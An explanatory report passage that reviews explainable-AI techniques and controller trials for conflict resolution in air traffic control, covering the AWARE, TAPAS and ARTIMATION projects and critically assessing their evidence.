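AWARE, a SESAR project, avoids the fidelity problem by using a resolver that people can read directly. In *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026) describe this resolver as a set of fixed rules with no machine learning. The project's assistant for controllers keeps flight plans, radar data, airspace information and weather in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. A link might record that a flight has a certain cruising level, or that a waypoint lies in the next sector.

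For each conflict, the tool tries a list of manoeuvres on both aircraft. It can send an aircraft up to its planned level early, send it direct to a later waypoint, postpone or interrupt a climb or descent, or change its level by 1,000 or 2,000 feet. It predicts the result if the pilot acts at once, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and treats a manoeuvre as conflict-free only if all three predictions are clear. It ranks the conflict-free manoeuvres by safety and the controller's workload, then by efficiency, then by how little they change the flight level. It breaks any remaining tie by moving the aircraft that is farther from the closest point of approach, and then by choosing the manoeuvre that skips fewer waypoints. It stores the reason for each rejection.

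One test used Swiss traffic from July 2025, with entry times altered to create conflicts. An aircraft was cruising at flight level 370 while another descended towards the same level, two minutes from their closest point of approach. The tool rejected climbing the cruising aircraft or levelling off the descending one at flight level 380, because a third aircraft was at that level. It also rejected sending the descending aircraft lower, because of other traffic. Sending the cruising aircraft direct to its second or third waypoint would resolve the conflict. The tool chose the second, which changed the route less, and flagged that the controller would have to coordinate with the next sector.

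This record shows why the tool didn't propose the obvious climb, which a controller is likely to ask. It also accurately describes how the tool reached its answer. But the rules can be crude. The flight data don't include the point where an aircraft will start its descent, so the tool rules out a climb once the aircraft has covered 75% of its route. The explanation "too late in the flight to climb" would then accurately describe the rule the tool applied, but that rule is a rough guess. The tool also can't propose heading or speed changes, so it could never suggest A's 15-degree turn in the crossing example.

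In November 2025, controllers tried the assistant at the Malmö control centre. A pop-up beside the aircraft labels showed the chosen manoeuvre, which they could accept or cancel with a click. In interviews afterwards, nine controllers, who worked for services in several countries and in different types of airspace, said that informal local arrangements missing from any written agreement strongly influence how they hand over traffic. A knowledge graph can't use such an arrangement, or cite it as a reason, until somebody enters it. The sessions collected opinions on the concept and did not measure the effect of the stored reasons.

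### Scoring the inputs

A score for each input takes less reading than a tree. With a neural network, researchers often use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Mehmeti and colleagues did this for their program that steers a single aircraft round a no-fly zone. At every step, they took the highest of the three Q-values, computed its gradient with respect to each of the six inputs, and drew the sizes as a bar chart, known as a saliency map:

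Saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Early in a sample flight, the chart's bars for the no-fly zone and the target were fairly balanced. As the aircraft passed the zone, the bars for the two coordinates of the zone's centre became the tallest. On the final approach, the target's bars dominated. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

The zone's centre is at (20, 20) on every flight, so the program has never had to use those two numbers to locate the zone. It could have learned which part of the square to avoid from the aircraft's own coordinates.

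Each artificial neuron in the network's first layer multiplies the six inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant, giving b + w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆. The last two inputs are always 20, so their terms add up to 20(w₅ + w₆). An engineer could add that number to each neuron's b and delete both inputs. The new network would give the same Q-values and the aircraft would fly the same routes, but the chart would no longer have its tallest bars.

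The bars show how the Q-value would change if the zone moved a little, according to a network that was never trained on a zone that moves. They therefore can't show that the program uses the zone's position. A better test would be to move the zone a few miles and see whether the aircraft flies round the new position or the old one.

Even with a moving zone, the chart would explain the size of the highest Q-value, not the choice of turn. If being near the target adds 50 points to all three options, the bar for distance will be tall even though distance didn't affect the decision. The gradient of the difference between two options' Q-values, such as right minus straight on, would be more useful. The inputs also overlap, because the aircraft's coordinates determine its distance from the target. Changing one while holding the other fixed, as the gradient does, usually gives a combination that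 can't occur.

Guo and colleagues avoid some of these problems. They shift the position and speed of each aircraft at random, a thousand times, while keeping every aircraft on its route and on the same side of each intersection. They fit a linear formula that relates the shifts to the network's preference for each action, so speeding up, slowing down and holding speed each get their own scores. In one case, an aircraft held its speed with one aircraft ahead and another behind. The aircraft ahead was closer, but the one behind scored higher. Guo and colleagues suggest this was because the aircraft in the middle was the slowest, so the one behind was catching up. They intended these scores for certification agencies to use afterwards, and the tree for operators to use in real time.

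Two general-purpose methods, LIME and SHAP, also score inputs. LIME varies the inputs around one decision and fits a simple model to the results, much as Guo and colleagues do. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the inputs. Suppose the average score is 100 and the score in this situation is 60. Knowing only the distance to another aircraft would lower the score to 80, and knowing only the heading would lower it to 90. Distance accounts for 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after heading, so its share is the average, 25. Heading gets the remaining 15 of the 40 points. The shares always add up to the full difference, but they depend on what counts as average traffic, and computing them may involve combinations of positions and headings that never occur.

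### Splitting the score by purpose

A controller may care more about what the resolver was trying to achieve than about which input mattered, but an ordinary Q-value doesn't show the resolver's aim. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, point out that safety and progress can't be separated once a single reward has combined them. They train two networks from the start, one to estimate safety and the other to estimate progress towards the destination.

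With two networks, the invented Q-values from the earlier no-fly-zone example could split as follows (the parts are invented too):

| Option | Safety | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | 106 | 96 |
| Straight on | −45 | 166 | 121 |
| Right | −12 | 146 | 134 |

Flying straight on is the quickest way to the target, and the program turns right only for safety. If the parts for flying straight on had been −12 and 133, the total would have been the same, but the program would have turned right to make better progress. A controller might want to look for a hazard in the first case and overrule the advisory in the second.

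The split still doesn't show which aircraft caused the −45 or when the danger would arise. The parts also have to be based on the same future decisions. If the safety network's score is calculated as though the aircraft will always take the safest option from now on, but the real program sometimes selects a less safe option to make progress, the score will be too optimistic.

Wang and colleagues report that separating the two goals improved the program's performance and made it easier to explain. In their simulation, one aircraft chose its own route through traffic on fixed airways, and no controllers took part.

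### Explaining the traffic or explaining the model

The solution space diagram describes the traffic and needs no information about the resolver, so it would look the same whether the advice came from a neural network or a colleague. Surrogate trees, saliency maps and split Q-values describe the resolver. Machine learning can be used for either purpose. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025), for example, proposes a learned framework that describes the traffic and the mental picture controllers form of it.

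A picture of the traffic is enough to check a single advisory. If the resolver proposes heading 105 and that heading is shaded, the controller can see the mistake whatever caused it. If the heading is open, the advice is safe for now, even if the resolver turns every aircraft 15 degrees right regardless of the traffic. But the picture won't reveal this pattern, so it won't help anyone predict when the resolver will go wrong. Engineers and certifiers need a faithful explanation of the model for that.

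Researchers have tested the two kinds of explanation on very different people:

| Technique | What it explains | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Solution space diagram | Traffic | Controllers and trainees |
| Travel space with the planner's cells | Traffic and planner | Ten students and staff |
| AWARE's rules and stored reasons | Resolver | Controllers, nine of them interviewed |
| TAPAS's surrogate trees | Learned model | Flow managers |
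| Soft decision trees | Learned model | Simulated traffic only |
| Saliency maps | Learned model | Simulated traffic only |
| Split Q-values | Learned model | Simulated traffic only |

In these studies, the techniques that describe the inside of a learned model have thus reached a flow manager planning the next day's traffic, but not controllers. ARTIMATION, however, showed controllers its heat maps and storyboards.

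## What happened when controllers worked with TAPAS's learned resolver?

TAPAS put a learned resolver in front of working controllers without trying to explain the network behind it.

### How the resolver chose a clearance

SACTA, the platform that Spanish controllers use, sent the prototype new radar tracks and flight plans every 30 seconds. *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes what the software did with them.

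The software first projected every flight 10 minutes ahead at its current speed. If an aircraft was close to its planned route and heading roughly the right way, the software assumed it would follow the plan. Otherwise it assumed the aircraft would hold its present course. If an aircraft was changing level, the software projected its path only as far as the next level, which at 1,000 feet a minute is at most a minute away.

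When the projections showed a conflict, the resolver chose one of 32 actions for each aircraft involved. An aircraft could climb or descend one level, turn 10 or 20 degrees either way, speed up or slow down by 7 knots, fly direct to one of its next four waypoints, or carry on. Turns and speed changes lasted between 30 seconds and three minutes.

These options are coarse. In the earlier example of aircraft A and B, a 10-degree turn falls just short of the minimum separation, and a 20-degree turn gives almost twice the minimum. The speed changes are very small, since flying 7 knots faster for three minutes puts an aircraft only a third of a mile further ahead.

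The resolver learned to choose through graph convolutional reinforcement learning. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. Here the points are aircraft, and a line joins any two in conflict. The network's input for each aircraft includes its altitude, speed and course, and the positions of its next four waypoints. Its input for each line describes the conflict, including the time to the closest point of approach (CPA) and the distance between the aircraft at that point.

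The network then combines each aircraft's information with that of its neighbours in the graph, giving some neighbours more weight than others. It does this step, called convolution, twice. Suppose aircraft A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C. After the first convolution, the network's description of B includes some information about C. After the second, its description of A does too, so A can move out of the way if C limits what B can do. Finally, the network gives each of A's 32 options a Q-value.

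In training, an aircraft lost 10 points for each alert, meaning a conflict only seconds away, and 5 for each loss of separation. It lost fewer points for turning, changing speed or straying from its planned exit point. Vouros and colleagues left out differences between aircraft types, so the network had no information about how high or fast a particular aircraft could fly.

The team built its training scenarios from 2019 traffic near Barcelona. The best version of the network was trained on 36 scenarios in batches of six and solved 90% of the conflicts in six new scenarios. A version trained on 30 scenarios all at once solved 96% of the conflicts in those, but only 37.5% in the new ones. The 90% is a rough figure because six scenarios contain few conflicts. It was also measured on traffic near Barcelona, whereas the controllers tried the resolver on traffic over Madrid.

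### A table instead of an explanation module

Before building the display, the team asked controllers what they would need to see. The controllers wanted to know how the software had assessed the conflict, what each proposed action would lead to, and how the alternatives ranked. Vouros and colleagues reasoned that controllers have little or no time to study detailed explanations during a conflict, and that the added workload of constant detail could outweigh its benefit. They therefore followed the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation, such as being relevant, clear and brief, and let controllers choose when to open more detail.

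Valle and colleagues describe a display with a table at the top that listed each conflict, the aircraft involved, their altitudes, the times at which the conflict would start and end, and the time of the closest point of approach. The table also showed whether an earlier clearance had caused the conflict. A red bar indicated severity, which the software calculated by adding two scores, one based on how much of the required separation would remain and the other on how fast the aircraft were closing. Another table listed possible clearances for each aircraft, ranked by how likely they were to solve the conflict. The display also included a map of the conflict, with a separate view of the vertical dimension.

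Valle and colleagues call this transparency and reserve "explainability" for information about how a model works internally. The table still gave controllers reasons based on the traffic to accept or reject an advisory. It might show that a turn would create a new conflict, but not why the network scored that turn above a climb.

Vouros and colleagues' design did include one item about the network itself. When an aircraft was in several conflicts at once, a heat map would show how much weight the network gave to each of the other aircraft. Valle and colleagues' account of the trial doesn't mention the heat map, so there is no evidence of whether it helped.

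### Three days with Madrid traffic

TAPAS tested its software at three levels of automation from the European ATM Master Plan, the plan for modernising Europe's air traffic management. At levels 1 and 2, a person starts every action. Level 1 is close to present practice, while at level 2 the software gives more support, proposing solutions that the person can carry out or refuse. At level 3, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the system implements its own decisions while the person monitors it. The software therefore gives advisories in the usual sense only up to level 2.

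The conflict trial lasted three days and used two en-route sectors of the Madrid control centre, Domingo upper and Toledo upper, both above flight level 345. The controllers worked for ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service provider, and knew the airspace. They handled one sector at a time, using recorded traffic from three days in June and July 2019. A pseudo-pilot answered for all the aircraft, and the controllers worked without the planning colleague who would normally assist them.

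Valle and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part, so "most users" in their report could mean three people or a dozen. They also give no acceptance rates or response times, so their findings summarize what controllers said and what observers noticed.

The controllers picked up the display quickly and said they needed little or no extra training. They found the conflict alerts and proposed actions very useful. The map of the conflict added nothing to what they could already see on the radar screen. The display was on a second monitor at first, but the team later moved it onto the radar screen. The controllers valued this because they did not want to look away from the traffic.

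They could hide columns, and said that in practice they would probably keep only five pieces of information:

- which aircraft were in conflict
- how long they had before the conflict
- the separation at the CPA
- the best solution
- when or where the aircraft should return to its flight plan afterwards

The last item matters because after an aircraft turns to avoid a conflict, someone has to remember to return it to its flight plan. Valle and colleagues list incomplete resolutions, such as those that leave out this return, among the things that could reduce trust.

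The controllers also wanted to see a single solution by default, with the option to look for more. CORA's ranked list had caused similar trouble years earlier.

Some of the controllers' requests concerned the resolver itself. They wanted it to respect an aircraft's ceiling and performance, and to follow basic rules of the job, such as descending an aircraft that already plans to descend. Vouros and colleagues had left aircraft performance out of the model. A better explanation could have made this fault easier to see, but the engineers would have to change the resolver to fix it.

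### Accepting a solution they would not have chosen

Controllers often had a different solution in mind but tended to accept the resolver's if it solved the conflict. They may have been more tolerant than the Irish controllers in MUFASA, who rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, but the two results are hard to compare. MUFASA's researchers had encouraged controllers to be choosy and counted every rejection, while TAPAS reports only a general tendency.

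The controllers may also have had little choice but to accept the advice, because conflicts often appeared with very little time to solve them and instruct the pilots. One cause may have been the short look-ahead for aircraft that were changing level. MUFASA's controllers accepted more advice when they were busy, and those in TAPAS were working without a planner. A controller with a minute left and a workable clearance on the screen has a good reason to use it, whatever they think of it.

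Acceptance also means something different at level 3, where the software has already acted. A controller who disagrees has to cancel an instruction and give the pilot another one, so leaving a mediocre clearance alone is easier and may well be safer. Valle and colleagues report acceptance at both levels together, although at level 3 it may mean only that the controller did not intervene.

José Manuel Cordero, who coordinated the project, is more enthusiastic about the outcome. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, he says that observation and feedback indicated "impressive user acceptance". The controllers did find the tool usable and its solutions tolerable, but it is hard to say how impressive that was without a count of the advisories they refused or a comparison with another tool.

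### Who takes over when the software fails?

The controllers considered levels 1 and 2 feasible in the form they had tried, but disagreed about level 3. They worried mainly that a controller who only monitors will gradually lose the skill to control traffic and be unable to take over safely when the software fails in a complex situation. They thought level 3 would need a degraded mode, in which the system warns of its own malfunction, and enough training for controllers to take back control.

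The team ran some level 3 sessions in which the prototype malfunctioned. In every one, the controller noticed and solved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues expected this, because the participants were well-trained controllers.

These sessions show that a skilled controller could recover from the malfunctions the team chose. The controllers were worried about someone who has mostly watched the software for several years, and no such controller exists yet to take part in a trial. The people in Madrid had been controlling traffic themselves until that week. They were also testing a prototype, so they had good reason to watch it closely, whereas a controller who has seen it work every day for a year might not.

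The published account does not describe the malfunctions or give the time the controllers took to notice them. A resolver that stops producing clearances is much easier to catch than one that keeps producing plausible clearances, a few of which are wrong. The sessions also do not show whether the table helped, because the controllers may have noticed the problem on the radar screen alone.

### The black box that flow managers already trusted

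TAPAS had tested its flow-management prototype several months earlier. Flow managers worked through eight exercises. In some they worked by hand, in some they chose from the software's proposals, and in some the software acted alone. They had much more information than the controllers later had, including arguments for and against each delay drawn from the surrogate trees, but they had little use for most of that detail in live work.

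The flow managers asked for a summary. The software explained its plan flight by flight, but they think about sectors and wanted to know how many flights a measure would affect and how much delay it would save. Kravaris and colleagues accept that it is very difficult for a person to master the system's complexity and fully understand its explanations. The managers still wanted to be able to trace a measure back to individual flights when needed. They also wanted a guarantee that the software would not favour particular airlines or countries, which a list of reasons for one flight's delay cannot provide.

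Unlike the controllers, the flow managers agreed that level 3 was feasible, and they thought it would need few explanations. Their precedent was CASA (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation), a black box they already trust because it works. CASA is the EUROCONTROL program that assigns ground delays to flights when a flow manager restricts traffic into a crowded sector.

The project's own figures complicate this. Kravaris and colleagues counted the hotspots in Spanish airspace on three busy days in July 2019, before and after the delays that flights actually received. They also counted how many remained when TAPAS's network assigned the delays instead:

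| Day | Hotspots at the start | After the actual delays | After the network's delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 99 | 38.4 |
| 8 July | 79 | 81 | 4.6 |
| 14 July | 92 | 74 | 4.8 |

The network's figures are averages over many runs, and Kravaris and colleagues caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The network also imposed about four times as much delay per flight. Even so, the existing process left most of the hotspots in place on all three days. CASA may not have caused this, since it only allocates delays for the restrictions that people request, and staff expect to deal with some hotspots on the day itself. But if flow managers trust CASA, they must have reasons beyond its record of removing hotspots.

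Flow managers have used CASA for years, and according to Kravaris and colleagues it follows a simple "first-come-first-regulated" rule. Flow managers may not see how CASA arrived at a particular delay, but they can know what kind of decision to expect and that it does not depend on the airline. TAPAS's network had no such rule, and it considered all of Spain at once. CASA is therefore a weak precedent for trusting a learned program without explanation.

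The trial also made automation look better than it would in practice. In the manual exercises, which represented current practice, the managers had to work out delays without CASA and found it very difficult to solve everything by hand, even for Madrid alone. The software did well with light and medium overloads but created very high delays when an overload was heavy or long. In reality, staff would also change how the airspace is divided into sectors.

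### Does reliability matter more than explanation?

SESAR's public statements and the project's final paper differ on how important explanations are. After the flow trial, SESAR JU announced that the results helped to confirm explainability as a key element in developing trust. SESAR JU's *TAPAS*, a summary of the whole project, states that controllers need a deeper understanding of the software's solutions than people whose work is not safety-critical. In the final paper, Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in the system more than they need explanations, especially for conflict resolution. They think trust comes from using the software and seeing it produce good solutions, and that it can disappear quickly after a bad failure.

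Part of the disagreement is about when explanations are useful. Valle and colleagues found that people wanted explanations during training and stopped consulting them once they understood the software's approach. A controller could therefore need to understand the software more deeply than a flow manager does, but have less use for an explanation while resolving a conflict.

The evidence for preferring reliability comes from questionnaires, debriefings and over-the-shoulder observation. Valle and colleagues describe no run in which controllers received the same advisories on a black-box display. Every controller had the table, so when they said more information would not have changed their understanding, they were comparing the table with a fuller display they had to imagine. Their answers can't show how they would have managed with less information.

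The information they chose to keep suggests that some explanation was useful, since the time to the conflict and the separation at the CPA are both reasons to act on an advisory. Valle and colleagues also report that users seemed to find it more valuable to see a solution's impact before deciding than to have the explanations. But the predicted impact is also an explanation in the broad sense, because it tells the controller why the solution is worth accepting. The controllers seem to have wanted to know what would happen if they followed an advisory, and to have had little interest in how the network reached it.

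Papadopoulos, Bastas and colleagues (2024) call the resolver ResoLver in a later article, *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers*, and state that controllers validated its approach to transparency. If this refers to the same kind of feedback, controllers considered the information sufficient, but this does not show whether they made better decisions with it. TAPAS was also at a very early stage, with CORDIS putting it at the first of the nine technology readiness levels and partly at the second. Valle and colleagues themselves call for more research with a wider range of human performance measures.

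The trial did not test reliability properly either. The team did not compare controllers' trust in a good resolver with their trust in a poor one, and three days is too short to watch trust grow, collapse and recover. Controllers may well care most about whether the advice works. They said so, and their complaints about aircraft performance and missing return instructions concerned the advice itself.

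However, experience is a slow way to find out how reliable a resolver is. If it fails on one conflict in ten, as it did in the Barcelona test, a controller who watches 30 conflicts has only a 4% chance of seeing no failure. If it fails on one in a hundred, the chance is 74%. A controller would therefore probably notice a bad resolver soon, but could work with a fairly good one for a long time and come to trust it too much.

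The controller would then have to recognise the rare bad advisory, and the table might not help because its figures come from the same projection the resolver uses. If the software projects an aircraft along its flight plan and the aircraft doesn't follow it, the advisory and the predicted separation will both be wrong. Vouros and colleagues' design includes a field that shows whether the software used the flight plan or the current course, but this was not among the five items the controllers wanted to keep.

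## Did heat maps and storyboards help controllers in ARTIMATION?

ARTIMATION ran the comparison that TAPAS had left out, giving people advisories with and without an explanation. However, the advisories came from a genetic algorithm, an optimiser that solves each conflict from scratch and doesn't learn from past traffic. According to CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, the project did train models, but for a separate tool that predicts delays.

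### How the algorithm searches

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes each of the algorithm's candidate solutions as a set of routes, one for each aircraft, with some routes changed and others left alone. In one of the project's examples, flight RYR448 turns twice and then continues on its way, while flight ROT128 keeps its original route.

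The algorithm scores every candidate on how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many orders the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus a few weaker ones so that it doesn't settle too early on one type of solution. It then makes new candidates by combining parts of old ones (crossover) and changing some of them at random (mutation). After many rounds, it proposes the best candidate it has found.

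In the earlier example, aircraft A flies east and B flies north towards the same point. Early candidates might leave both alone, turn A right by 10 degrees, or turn A right by 30 degrees. Leaving both alone ends in a collision, and the 10-degree turn brings the aircraft slightly closer than the legal minimum. The 30-degree turn gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of 14.6 miles but requires a long detour. If a mutation cuts the turn from 30 degrees to 16, the CPA is 7.9 miles and the detour is shorter, so the new candidate scores better than all three.

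### Turning discarded candidates into a picture

The search produces many candidates, both good and bad, and the project used them to build its explanations. It compared three displays.

The black-box display showed the new routes, where and in what sequence the controller should give the orders, and the minimum distance between the aircraft. That distance is arguably a reason to accept the advisory, so even this display gave some explanation. Its contents were close to the short list of items that TAPAS's controllers had wanted to keep.

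The heat map overlaid coloured zones on the proposed solution. The software blurred each candidate route into a soft band and added the bands together, so density was high where many candidates passed. It did this separately for good and bad candidates and drew the results as green and red areas. In one scene, the colours showed that KLM1258 and EZY208 had to turn left, while AFR3218 could turn left or carry on. The point where green changed to red showed how long the controller could wait before turning an aircraft.

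Some manoeuvres shown in red would still keep aircraft legally separated. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, give the boundary between green and red as 7 miles, 2 more than the legal minimum. In the crossing example, A would have to turn 14.2 degrees to reach green, about 4 degrees more than it needs for legal separation.

Adding the candidates together also hides which manoeuvres belonged to the same solution. Turning either A 15 degrees right or B 15 degrees left solves the conflict, so both turns could appear in green. But if the controller ordered both, each aircraft would turn to pass behind the other, and they would collide after about four minutes. Cartocci and colleagues explain that where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass only if the other changes its route enough. The controller has to work out that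 condition from the picture.

The density also depends on where the algorithm searched. A blank area may be unsafe, or the algorithm may have tried few candidates there. The solution space diagram doesn't have this problem, because it calculates the result for every heading.

The storyboard was a series of pictures. According to *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), an interim account of the trial, it showed up to three things: a timeline of the solution with the aircraft's positions at each order, an alternative that would also work but less efficiently, and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do if they didn't act straight away. The turn that A needs roughly doubles if the controller waits two and a half minutes. A limit solution would show that increase, which neither of the other displays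 did directly.

These methods wouldn't transfer easily to a learned resolver. TAPAS's network scored 32 options for each aircraft rather than producing thousands of discarded routes. Engineers could simulate the options and colour the results, but the picture would explain the traffic, not how the network scored the options.

### What the participants did

Twenty-one people took part in the trial, which ran from July to October 2022 at the aviation school ENAC in Toulouse. The body of the 2024 paper describes 11 experts and 10 students, but its abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which members of the project helped write, also gives 11 professionals and 10 students, so the abstract is probably wrong.

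Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who now worked in research or training. The experts were 41 years old on average and had about 15 years of operational experience. The students averaged 22 and were about to leave for their first control centres.

The researchers built ten scenarios from a 2016 traffic recording, set in a fictitious training sector. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft to them or by changing the surrounding traffic, and checked the difficulty with three controllers.

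In each scenario, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic. They then saw the advisory on one of the three displays for up to 60 seconds, and could move on after 30. After that, they drew the solution they would choose themselves and answered questions. Everyone used every display, in varying order. According to the 2024 paper, each display came with three scenarios. The first was for practice, and the data came from the other two, one easy and one hard.

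This setup allowed a clean comparison of displays, but it left out most of a controller's job. Participants didn't have to watch the rest of a sector, talk to pilots or deal with the consequences of a decision. The fixed viewing time also meant that a display couldn't save anyone more than 30 seconds, however quickly they understood it. Cocchioni and colleagues call the simulation low fidelity, whereas Cartocci and colleagues call the simulator high fidelity. Both descriptions may be fair, since participants did an unrealistic task in a realistic room.

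Participants never carried out an advisory, so the trial did not measure acceptance as this report uses the word. The drawings could have shown how often people adopted the proposed solution, but the published results are based only on questionnaires, debriefings and recordings of brain activity.

### The plain display came out ahead

In the 2024 analysis, participants found the black-box display more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) and the storyboard (p < .001). The acceptability score combined responses to two statements, that the participant would like to use the tool in future and that they liked the interface. A p-value of .033 means that if people found the black-box display and the heat map equally acceptable, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100.

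Participants also found the black-box display easier to use than the storyboard (p = .049). Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

The result for understanding is stranger. Participants gave the black-box display a higher score than the storyboard (p = .030), although the storyboard contained much more about why the solution made sense. The score merged two statements that measure different things, whether the solution was easy to understand and whether the person understood why the software had proposed it. The interim paper gives separate averages for nine of the experts, on a scale from 1 to 5:

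| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution easy to understand, easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution easy to understand, hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Understood why it was proposed, easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Understood why it was proposed, hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
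| Would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| Liked the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

For these experts, the explanations made the solution harder to take in and did not improve their sense of why the software had proposed it. They may have worked out the reason from the routes alone. Nobody tested whether their understanding was correct, so an expert who had guessed the wrong reason could still have given a rating of 5.

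The 2024 paper reprints most of these averages without saying that they come from nine people. The averages can't describe all 21 participants, because 21 whole-number ratings can't average 4.56. The paper also gives the heat map's average for future use as 2.23 instead of the original 2.33, and nine whole-number ratings can't average 2.23.

The interim paper concludes that more explanation increased trust and situational awareness. Its evidence for trust is the row on confidence, where the heat map scored three points more than the black-box display when the answers of all nine people were added up. One person changing their answer from 2 to 5 would account for the whole difference. The full sample did not confirm it, yet the 2024 paper's conclusion still lists improved trust among the project's outcomes.

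### Why the experts wanted less on the screen

In the debriefings, all 11 experts said they preferred the black-box display, though one also liked the idea of the heat map. Their main reason was time, since the black-box display was easy to understand and let them decide sooner. One expert said a controller has "one second" to understand a tool's proposal.

They also complained that the coloured zones hid other information on the radar screen and made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. Red normally means a controller must act immediately, but on the heat map it only marked routes to avoid. Experts thought the storyboard would need a second screen or an augmented-reality display, and worried that reading it would distract them from other events in the sector.

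The trial is evidence against these particular displays more than against explanation in general. A cleaner heat map in different colours might have done better. The participants also had little practice with these displays, while the plain one resembled tools they already knew. But reading the reasons would still take time, even with a better design.

Most participants saw little use for advice on a conflict between two aircraft, which they could solve themselves. They thought the black-box display might help with three or more aircraft, or when they were very busy. They generally considered the heat map and storyboard less useful in those situations, because more traffic made the picture more complicated.

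The experts also disagreed with the algorithm's priorities. They sometimes move several aircraft a little so that no single flight has to make a long detour, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft, as expected from software that penalizes every order. The experts told the researchers they were unsure which parameters the algorithm used. The heat map showed which routes were safe but not how the algorithm weighed distance against the number of orders. A line of text stating that the algorithm favors solutions with few orders might have answered their question better than either picture.

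Several participants said that they doubted their own plan when an advisory differed from it, and students mentioned this more often than experts. One controller was reluctant to accept anybody else's solution because it might leave them "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly if it went wrong. Showing the software's solution in more detail doesn't remove this conformance problem.

### Experts and students

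Students gave higher scores than experts did on every scale: understanding, usability, trust, acceptability, situational awareness and expected effect on their work. The difference in trust was significant at p = .009. Students also agreed with the advisories more often, most clearly with the heat map. The 2024 paper gives the students' agreement rate as 90, but the sentence breaks off before the experts' figure.

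When Hurter and colleagues analysed the groups separately, experts found the black-box display significantly more acceptable than either alternative, while students showed no significant difference between the three. Students who liked the heat map said that it was attractive and left them free to find their own solution, for example to avoid bad weather that the algorithm might not have considered. One participant found a coloured area easier to remember than a number of degrees.

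However, the published accounts exaggerate the students' enthusiasm for the heat map. Both the 2024 paper and a later one by Cartocci and colleagues state that students generally preferred it, but the 2024 paper also reports that six students wanted to use the black-box display in future, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

Hurter and colleagues suggest that experts were biased towards familiar tools. In the debriefings, experts seemed to prefer their own solution unless the software's was better, while students gave both equal weight. That makes the students more open to new tools, but it could also make them easier to mislead. The researchers did not deliberately include bad advisories, so the trial can't show whether the experts were too suspicious or the students too trusting. Age and experience were also almost perfectly linked in this sample, with the oldest student eight years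 younger than the youngest expert.

### Measuring workload and liking with EEG

Participants wore a headset with eight electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Cartocci and colleagues used the recordings to calculate one index of workload and one of acceptance.

Both indices use brain rhythms in particular frequency bands. The researchers set the bands for each person by recording a minute with eyes closed and finding the frequency of the strongest alpha rhythm. If that was 10 cycles a second, the alpha band ran from 8 to 12 and the theta band from 4 to 8. The workload index is a ratio:

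Workload = theta at the front of the head / alpha at the back

When people work harder mentally, theta activity at the front of the head tends to rise and alpha activity at the back tends to fall. Both changes raise the ratio of theta to alpha. For example, if theta rises from 6 to 7 units and alpha falls from 4 to 3.5, the ratio goes from 1.5 to 2.

The other index, called approach-withdrawal, compares the two sides of the forehead:

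Approach-withdrawal = alpha on the right − alpha on the left

Strong alpha usually indicates that the brain area underneath is less active. The theory behind the index links the left side to approaching something desirable and the right side to withdrawing from something unpleasant. More alpha on the right therefore suggests that the left side, associated with approach, is relatively more active. Researchers have used the index to study reactions to tastes, anti-smoking advertisements and poetry.

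Cartocci and colleagues compared only the black-box display and the heat map. They report lower workload with the heat map (p = .034), with no sign that the effect differed between experts and students. If the result holds up, it is a point in favour of the heat map, since the experts had predicted that explanations would add to their workload.

The paper reports an effect size of .016 and labels it partial eta squared, a measure that leaves out the steady differences between people. But by the sums in the paper's table, .016 is the display's share of all the variation, including those differences, and partial eta squared would be about .22. The two figures are far apart because readings differed widely from person to person. The table implies that the heat map lowered the index by roughly 0.17, while a typical person differed from the average by about 0.7. The effect was therefore small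 compared with the differences between people, but not negligible compared with the variation within each person.

A lower index may also mean that participants needed less effort because the colours helped them, but it may equally mean that they stopped trying to read a cluttered picture. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that noise, fatigue and stress can affect EEG, and that they had no measures of speed, accuracy or errors to compare it with. The questionnaires also had no direct question about effort. The experts' prediction was about a working sector, where time spent on one conflict leaves less for the others, so a recording made while someone studies a single conflict can't test it.

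The result is also statistically fragile. The analysis tested whether the display affected four outcomes. If it had no effect, four independent tests would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. Two of the outcomes fell below .05, but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Cartocci and colleagues call their findings exploratory, but they also conclude that visual explanations "significantly alleviate cognitive load" and suggest that the tools could lead to fewer errors.

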